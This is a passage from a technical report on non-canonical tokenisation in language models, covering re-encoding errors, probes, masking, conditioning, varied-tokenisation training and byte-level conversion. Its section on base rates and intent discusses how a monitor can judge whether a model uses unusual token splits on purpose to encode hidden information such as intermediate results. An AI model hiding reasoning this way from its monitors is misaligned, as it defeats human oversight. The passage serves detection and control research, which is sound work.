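In the original run, the model wrote the answer in three steps. It could compute 7 + 8 = 15 and write 5, then compute 5 + 6 + 1 = 12 and write 2, and finally write the remaining 1. The transcript shows the answer as one token, as if the model had produced it in a single pass. A researcher probing for the carried digit would have no separate positions for "5" and "2" to examine, and one applying the logit lens at "=" would look for "521" when the model had predicted "5".

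The author trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows only that such an error is possible. In the author's experience, current models don't seem to write numbers in non-canonical tokens.

Ordinary words can cause smaller versions of the same problem. An analyst who re-encodes "HAVING" might measure the probability of "HAV" at a step where the model chose "H". When the encoder merges two tokens into one, every later position moves back by one, so saved labels or hidden states no longer line up with the new sequence.

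Re-encoding can also hide a failure that the analyst wants to find, such as the misreading of "advance", "d" that Busigin and Pinter observed. If a model wrote "advanced" as those two tokens and then continued strangely, re-encoding would replace them with the single token for "advanced" and so remove the cause of the strange continuation. The model would probably process the single token normally.

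Rerunning the model on the original token IDs avoids these errors but may not reproduce the hidden states exactly. The *T1* project used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. Tiny numerical differences between two programs can change which subnetworks process a token, so the project recorded those choices as well as the tokens.

### What hidden states could add

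When the token IDs are available, the round-trip test is exact and takes little compute, so a probe isn't needed to find non-canonical tokens, though it could help show whether an unusual split affected the model. Busigin and Pinter's early-layer probe predicts whether a model has failed to rebuild a split word. A monitor could find the split with the round-trip test, then use this probe to judge whether the model had misread the word.

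The probe can't replace the round-trip test, because Busigin and Pinter trained it only on non-canonical splits. It learned to distinguish good readings from bad ones, rather than canonical tokens from non-canonical ones. They also made the splits themselves, so the probe's accuracy on splits that a model generates is unknown.

In deeper layers, a probe trained on isolated words did much worse on words in sentences than one trained on words in context, because the state at the end of a word increasingly contains other information.

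It is not yet known whether hidden states represent non-canonicity as such. A 2026 research agenda for tokenisation left open whether a linear or nonlinear probe could identify it. Hidden states must contain some of the necessary information, because canonicity in BPE depends only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and probes can often recover the current and previous tokens from early layers. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore learn which pairs are non-canonical, even if the model itself does not represent that distinction.

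The behavioural evidence is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found that models were at or near chance at telling split words from real misspellings, which suggests that they don't have ready access to the difference. But GPT-4o-mini usually repeats its own non-canonical splits, so it must still have access to some trace of the original tokens.

A probe for non-canonical tokenisation could reach high accuracy by detecting simpler cues, because non-canonical sequences tend to have shorter tokens and to occur in rare words. To be convincing, a test should include comparisons with canonical sequences that have equally short tokens, as well as with misspelled words in canonical tokens. It should also use token pairs absent from the probe's training data, so that the probe can't succeed by memorising them.

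The probability that the model gave each emitted token is another imperfect signal. Non-canonical tokens are usually improbable, but so are many surprising words. The model gave the non-canonical form of " tongueless" a higher probability than the canonical form, so a search for improbable tokens could miss it.

### Base rates and intent

When a monitor finds a non-canonical token in a model's answer, the model may have learned to use such tokens for some purpose, or it may have produced this one by accident. The rarer such accidents are, the stronger the evidence that the token serves a purpose.

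In an invented set of 10,000 answers, 10 use non-canonical tokens for a purpose, and any in the other 9,990 are accidental. The table shows this example with three different rates of accidental use, taken from tests of real models.

| Source of the rate | Accidental rate per answer | Accidental cases | Share of flagged answers with a purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics in English | 0.05% | 5 | 67% |
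| Qwen2.5-0.5B, the same with a chat template | 5.2% | 519 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, translation into Turkish | 44.4% | 4,436 | 0.2% |

The same observation is therefore strong evidence in one setting and very weak evidence in another. The 67% is also uncertain, because the accident rate used to calculate it comes from one non-canonical answer in 2,048. A true rate of 0.27% is compatible with that result and would lower the share to 27%. If no answers used non-canonical tokens on purpose, every flagged answer would be an accident, however rare accidents were.

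Repeated splits of the same word add little evidence. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of splitting a certain word the first time it writes it. If each occurrence were independent, the probability of three splits in a row would be one in a million. But if the model repeats its first split in 88% of cases, as GPT-4o-mini did, the probability is about 0.9%, nearly 9,000 times higher.

Other innocent explanations need checking. The model may have been prompted to join two words, as in the tests with "key" and "board". Or the canonical token may be under-trained, which would lead the model to spell the string with more familiar tokens.

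Stronger evidence would be a rate of non-canonical tokenisation well above the normal one for the same model, language, task and sampling settings, spread over many different words. The evidence would be stronger still if the choice of tokenisation consistently correlated with something the text didn't show, such as an intermediate result, and continued to do so on new prompts. Testing on new prompts is essential because an analyst who searches through many possible relationships will find some by chance.

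An intervention could then test whether the tokenisation matters. The experimenter would replace the unusual tokens with canonical ones that spell the same text, then let the model continue. If its accuracy fell consistently, and fell much less after similar replacements elsewhere, the model was probably relying on the split. This wouldn't establish intent. The small addition model, for example, depended on separate digits because it had learned to add that way in training.

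## How can a model's tokenisation be controlled?

To control tokenisation, developers can stop a model from emitting non-canonical tokenisations, train it to handle them, or replace its subword vocabulary with single bytes. A service that accepts only text encodes every prompt canonically, but output is harder to control because the model generates the tokens itself.

### Masking one token

Masking sets to zero the probability of every token that would make the output non-canonical, then rescales the other probabilities. Suppose the toy model has just written "key", and only four tokens can follow.

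| Next token | Original probability | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| " to" | 0.60 | 0.606 |
| " is" | 0.30 | 0.303 |
| "." | 0.09 | 0.091 |
| "board" | 0.01 | 0 |

The tokeniser encodes "keyboard" as one token, so "key" followed by "board" fails the round-trip test. The software therefore masks "board" and divides the other three probabilities by their total, 0.99. After "key", the model can no longer finish the word "keyboard", because every other way of doing so is also non-canonical.

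The check takes little compute because, with BPE, the software has to test each candidate only against the last token. Vieira and colleagues also found a way to test a pair without encoding it again, by looking for a merge across the boundary between its tokens that the encoder would have applied first. In the toy vocabulary for "cat", the merges are a+t, then c+at, then c+a. The pair [ca, t] fails because building "ca" takes the third merge, but the first merge would already have joined "a" to "t".

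Real tokenisers complicate this test because most split text into chunks with hand-written rules before applying any merges. GPT-2, for example, encodes two consecutive line breaks as two tokens between "Hi," and "I" but as one token at the end of a text, so the same pair of tokens is canonical in one context and not in the other. Vieira and colleagues ran their test on a sample of canonical text and added exceptions for the pairs it wrongly rejected, which means the test occasionally accepts a non-canonical pair.

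### Masking versus conditioning

Masking slightly distorts the model's preferences. An alternative is to condition on the whole output being canonical, which gives each canonical sequence z the probability

g(z) = p(z) / Z,

where Z is the total probability of all canonical sequences. In the toy model, the only non-canonical sequence is "key", "board", with a probability of 0.0027, so Z is 0.9973.

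| Sequence | Original | Masking | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| keyboard | 0.7300 | 0.7300 | 0.7320 |
| key, to | 0.1620 | 0.1636 | 0.1624 |
| key, is | 0.0810 | 0.0818 | 0.0812 |
| key, . | 0.0243 | 0.0245 | 0.0244 |
| key, board | 0.0027 | 0 | 0 |

Masking moves all the freed probability to other sequences that start with "key". Conditioning spreads it across all canonical sequences in a way that preserves their relative probabilities, so Vieira and colleagues regard it as the correct solution.

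It is also harder to carry out. The exact method generates whole texts and discards the non-canonical ones, which takes 1/Z attempts on average. An approximation that needs less computation generates many texts with masking and weights each one by the product of the total probability left after masking at each step. A text that starts with "key" gets a weight of 0.99 and [keyboard] gets a weight of 1, which restores the original proportions.

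### Why the fit cannot get worse

The standard measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution p* to the model. It is the average, over sequences drawn from p*, of the logarithm of the true probability divided by the model's probability. Training text contains only canonical sequences, so only their probabilities count. Conditioning multiplies each of them by 1/Z, which gives

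KL(p* ‖ p) − KL(p* ‖ g) = −log Z.

Z cannot exceed 1, so the right-hand side is never negative. The improvement is 0.004 bits in the toy case and would be 1 bit if half of the model's output were non-canonical. Similarly, masking cannot make any canonical sequence less probable, because at each step it divides the surviving probabilities by a number no greater than 1.

This guarantee covers token sequences but, as Chatzi and colleagues point out, not text. For example, the original toy model writes the text "keyboard" with a probability of 0.7327, counting both tokenisations. Masking lowers this to 0.7300 and conditioning to 0.7320. If the right word were always "keyboard", both methods would make the model slightly worse at producing it.

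### How much the likelihood improves

Vieira and colleagues measured log-loss on held-out text from two English collections. Log-loss is the average number of bits a model uses to encode a text, so lower is better. Each cell gives the results for the original model, masking and conditioning, in that order.

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 201.0, 200.7, 199.1 | 369.2, 367.0, 367.3 |
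| GPT-2 large | 189.4, 188.9, 188.2 | 320.8, 319.1, 319.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 171.2, 171.1, 169.7 | 286.7, 284.4, 285.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 161.5, 161.5, 160.1 | 248.2, 245.8, 246.8 |

The gains are at most about 1%. The baseline also counts only the canonical tokenisation of each text, so the figures do not show whether the models got better at predicting the text itself.

The gain from conditioning is the same on both collections because it equals log(1/Z), which depends only on the model. For Llama-3.1-8B the gain is 1.4 bits, so Z is about 0.38. By this estimate, more than 60% of the texts the model writes without a prompt contain a non-canonical tokenisation, far more than in the English tasks described earlier. Unprompted output can include code and many languages, which probably explains much of the difference. If non-canonical texts were discarded, the model would have to generate about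 2.6 texts for each one kept.

Masking helps most on text where a model gives much of the probability to non-canonical tokenisations. On WikiText, masking usually beat conditioning. WikiText has unusual formatting, such as "@-@" for a hyphen, and GPT-2 gave the canonical tokenisation of one passage only 2.7% of the probability.

A third method builds the mask into the model's output layer and trains the model with it. An ordinary model has to use some of its parameters to learn which tokens are canonical, and training with the mask frees them for other patterns. Vieira and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two GPT-2 models, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. On Penn Treebank, ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 small lowered the log-loss from about 201 to 143.7 bits, and fine-tuning with the mask lowered it to 143.6, so nearly all the improvement came from training on similar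 text. Vieira and colleagues suggest that training a large model with the mask from the start might help more, but they lacked the resources to try.

### Canonical generation in practice

Better likelihood does not guarantee better writing. Chatzi and colleagues independently developed the same masking rule, which they call canonical generation, and tested it on everyday tasks. Their main technical addition is a faster way to sample.

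Their algorithm adds a random number, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability and ranks the tokens by the result. It then goes down the list and takes the first token that keeps the output canonical. This is equivalent to sampling from the masked probabilities, but it needs far fewer checks. After "key", the token "board" ranks first 1% of the time, so the algorithm makes 1.01 checks on average. Computing the masked probabilities would take one check for each token in the vocabulary, or 128,256 checks for Llama 3.

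The table shows the results for German output, with standard generation first and canonical generation second.

| Task and measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Translation (quality score) | 0.72, 0.70 | 0.73, 0.71 |
| Spell checking (closeness to the correct text) | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.74, 0.72 |
| Rephrasing (similarity of meaning) | 0.84, 0.84 | 0.89, 0.88 |
| School mathematics (accuracy) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.63, 0.62 |

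Canonical generation scored lower in six of the eight comparisons and higher in none, so it probably makes the output slightly worse. However, Chatzi and colleagues call the two methods comparable, and all the differences except Qwen's in translation are within the margin of error. One likely cause of the lower scores is that, as in the toy example, a model that has started a word with the wrong token has to write something else. Conditioning would avoid this, because it discards such texts and starts again.

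The average effect in normal use should be smaller than in the table, because the comparison covers only answers in which standard generation had produced a non-canonical token. It resampled each of these answers from that token on. The two methods give identical output in all other answers. Canonical generation took 0 to 0.003 seconds longer per token, on a base of about 0.02 seconds.

### Training on varied tokenisations

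Masking does nothing to help a model read non-canonical text. For that, developers can vary the tokenisation of the training data.

BPE-dropout, which dates from 2020, does this by randomly skipping merges during encoding. Suppose the encoder skips each available merge with a probability of 10% at every step. In the toy vocabulary, "cat" then has these probabilities:

| Result | What happens | Probability |
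|---|---|---|
| [cat] | Keeps a+t, then keeps c+at | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| [c, at] | Keeps a+t, then skips c+at | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| [ca, t] | Skips a+t, keeps c+a | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| [c, a, t] | Skips both | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

StochasTok, the method of Sims and colleagues, needs only the vocabulary, so it works with any tokeniser. It starts from the canonical tokens and repeatedly replaces a random token with two tokens that spell the same string. The setting α fixes the number of splits as a share of the original number of tokens. At α = 0.1, a text of 100 tokens gets 10 splits and grows to 110 tokens.

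Steger and colleagues found two weaknesses in this design. It chooses some tokenisations more often than others with the same number of pieces, and it cannot reach some at all. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol", "ution", because the first split would have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in their example vocabulary. They designed two replacements. StochasTok-Uni first decides how many splits each canonical token gets, then chooses with equal probability among all the ways to make them. Uniform-K chooses with equal probability among tokenisations of the whole text with a given number of splits, and can also move canonical boundaries.

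They compared the methods by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on the letter puzzles described earlier, using 10,000 training examples with ten random tokenisations each. The table gives the results at α = 0.1.

| Fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical prompts | Loss with random tokenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | 29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | 11.7 points |
| StochasTok-Uni | 94.8% | 8.8 points |
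| Uniform-K | 93.8% | 4.8 points |

At α = 0.5, all three random methods lost less than one point. The test prompts were tokenised uniformly at random, which may have favoured the two uniform methods. However, more even sampling also helped against a search for the most damaging tokenisation of each prompt. The model produced with Uniform-K still scored 69.6% under that search.

Random splits during pretraining were less effective on their own. In a 50-million-parameter model, they improved accuracy on the puzzles, even with canonical prompts, but accuracy still fell as the number of splits in the test prompts increased. Adding random splits during fine-tuning greatly reduced that fall.

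Steger and colleagues also tried varying the tokenisation in the prompt, without any training. Before each question, they gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ten solved examples whose text was split into tokens at random. On letter puzzles that were also tokenised at random, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 80.7%. The gains were much smaller on two benchmarks of general questions, from 73.8% to 76.0% and from 65.2% to 65.4%.

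As part of their explanation, they derived an upper limit on how far the output of a simplified one-layer transformer can move when k tokens change. The limit is proportional to √k, so four times as many changes double it. Training affects the formula only through the size of the weights, so the formula does not show that training on varied tokenisations makes a model more stable. The distances between hidden states for different tokenisations of a word are better evidence. As described earlier, these were smaller after fine-tuning on random tokenisations than after canonical fine-tuning, which fits the idea that the model had learned to treat the tokenisations as the same word.

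The method adds no computation when the model is used, but it lengthens the training sequences. Each split adds one token, so α = 1 doubles the length of the text it applies to. The tests cover only question answering, mostly with small models. They do not show how training on varied tokenisations affects the tokens a model writes in longer answers.

### Replacing subwords with bytes

A byte-level model has a vocabulary of 256 byte values and a few control symbols. Each text has exactly one byte sequence, so it has no non-canonical tokenisations. The model can still produce invalid UTF-8 by leaving a character incomplete.

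The main obstacle to byte-level models has been the computation they need. A token in Llama 3's vocabulary covers about 4.5 bytes on average, so a model that runs all its layers on every byte does several times as much computation on the same text. Training such a model from scratch also means giving up the training already done on a token-based one.

In 2026 a team from LMU Munich, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and other institutions reported in *Nature* a method called byteification, which converts existing models into byte-level ones. According to LMU Munich's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the conversion takes less than 1% of the training such a model usually needs and largely preserves the original model's performance. The converted models also outperform all previously published byte-level models of similar size.

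Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same work. Bolmo 7B is converted from Olmo 3 7B, Ai2's open model. A small network reads the bytes, and a boundary predictor groups them into patches of varying length. The original transformer processes these patches in place of tokens. Another small network uses the transformer's output to predict the next byte and the next boundary.

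Ai2 first froze the transformer and trained only the new parts to imitate the original model, using about 43 billion bytes of text. It then trained the whole model on another 173 billion bytes. Bolmo came close to Olmo 3 on a broad set of benchmarks and scored nearly 20 percentage points higher on tasks about characters. It writes about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for the token-based model.

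Developers may not have to repeat later training either. Ai2 took the difference between Olmo 3's weights before and after it was trained to follow instructions, and added it to the weights of Bolmo's transformer. Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, about the same as the trained Olmo 3's 66.9%. This works because Olmo 3's embeddings can be reset without a loss of performance, which may not be true of other models.

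A second conversion method suggests that the approach is not limited to one model family. In *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026) first trained a small network to turn the bytes of each token into a vector close to the token's original input embedding. They then trained the model to match the original's token predictions, and next to find the token boundaries by itself. Finally, they replaced the token output with a byte output. The whole process used about 125 billion bytes.

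| Original model | Average loss on eight benchmarks, byte input only | Average loss, byte input and output | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.26 points | 2.91 points | 56.0, 51.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.71 points | 2.19 points | 73.0, 68.5 |

In the Llama model, more than half of the average drop in score appeared only when the model had to write bytes as well as read them. On MMLU, the whole drop appeared with byte input alone, and the score rose slightly, from 51.6 to 51.8, when the model also wrote bytes.

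### What byte-level models cost now

*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compares token models with models trained on bytes from the start. All were small models with 1.28 billion parameters in their layers, trained to imitate Llama 3 8B on up to a trillion bytes of text. The byte models did worse than the token models with little computation but overtook them with more. The researchers predict an eventual advantage of up to 4% on average over several benchmarks, but they extrapolate this from fitted curves, beyond the training they carried out.

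Their best byte model matched the token model with one-sixth of the training text, but it used 6.3 times as much computation per unit of text. It therefore needed less text but no less computation, which would help most where good text is scarce.

To train that model, the team had to convert the larger model's token probabilities into byte probabilities. In their example, the larger model is partway through "Tiramisu" and gives the next tokens "isu", "isk" and "is" probabilities of 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125. After the bytes "i" and "s", the next byte is "u" if the token is "isu" and "k" if it is "isk". If the token is "is", the next byte is unknown without running the larger model again. Ignoring "is" gives "u" a probability of 0.8. The more accurate method adds an end-of-token marker to the byte vocabulary, which gives "u" a probability of 0.667, "k" 0.167 and the marker 0.167.

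The marker brings back the ambiguity that bytes were meant to remove. Such a model could produce the same text by writing "keyboard" followed by one marker, or "key", a marker, "board" and another marker. Bolmo also predicts boundaries as it writes, so it could in principle group the same bytes in different ways. It is unknown whether this happens often enough to matter.

Grouping bytes inside the model is the main way to reduce the computation. A hierarchical network, or H-Net, learns during training where to cut the text into chunks, and the larger part of the network runs only once per chunk. Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I*, a company report from October 2026, says that H-Nets with one level of chunks need up to three to five times less computation than comparable token-based transformers, and that a version with two levels outperformed an open-source transformer with 3 billion parameters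 while using a tenth of the computation and data. The second comparison is weaker evidence about tokenisation, because two separately developed models can differ in many other ways.

In October 2026, LMU Munich said byte-level models were not yet a viable alternative in practice. The converted models described here have at most 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well conversion works at the scale of the strongest current systems.

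### Matching the method to the purpose

Masking suits cases where the token IDs have to agree with the text. If all output is canonical, encoding a saved answer gives back the tokens the model wrote, apart from possible changes where stretches of text join. The same answer then always costs the same, and training software that re-encodes it doesn't update the model on the wrong tokens. Masking is a poor choice for researchers who want to know whether a model uses unusual tokens for some purpose, because it removes the behaviour they want to study. They need to store the original IDs instead.

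Training on varied tokenisations suits models that may receive non-canonical prompts, for example through a service that accepts token IDs. It also matters when developers edit a pretrained model or make it unlearn something, because changes made using only canonical text may not hold under other tokenisations.

Masking allows only one tokenisation of each text, while varied training presents many as normal. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing canonical tokens might make a model less robust to rare spellings and noisy or hostile input. Their guarantee of a better fit to the data also depends on the training data being canonical. If the data contain "key" followed by "board", masking gives that sequence a probability of zero, which makes the fit worse.

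Developers could avoid most of this conflict by varying the tokenisation of prompts only. Training raises the probability of whatever tokens it treats as the correct output. If "key", "board" appears only in prompts and the loss covers only canonical answers, the model can learn to read the split without being taught to write it. In pretraining, the model has to predict every token, so random splits in the text also train it to write them. Developers could then apply masking when a model trained on varied prompts generates text, but none of these studies tests the combination.

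Byte-level models are the better choice for work that depends on individual characters, such as spelling, some code and biological sequences. They also handle text that stops in the middle of a word. For example, if a prompt ends with "key", masking rules out "board", while a byte-level model can continue with "b". Converting a good token-based model to bytes now takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch, but it still requires training on over a hundred billion bytes, while masking requires no training.
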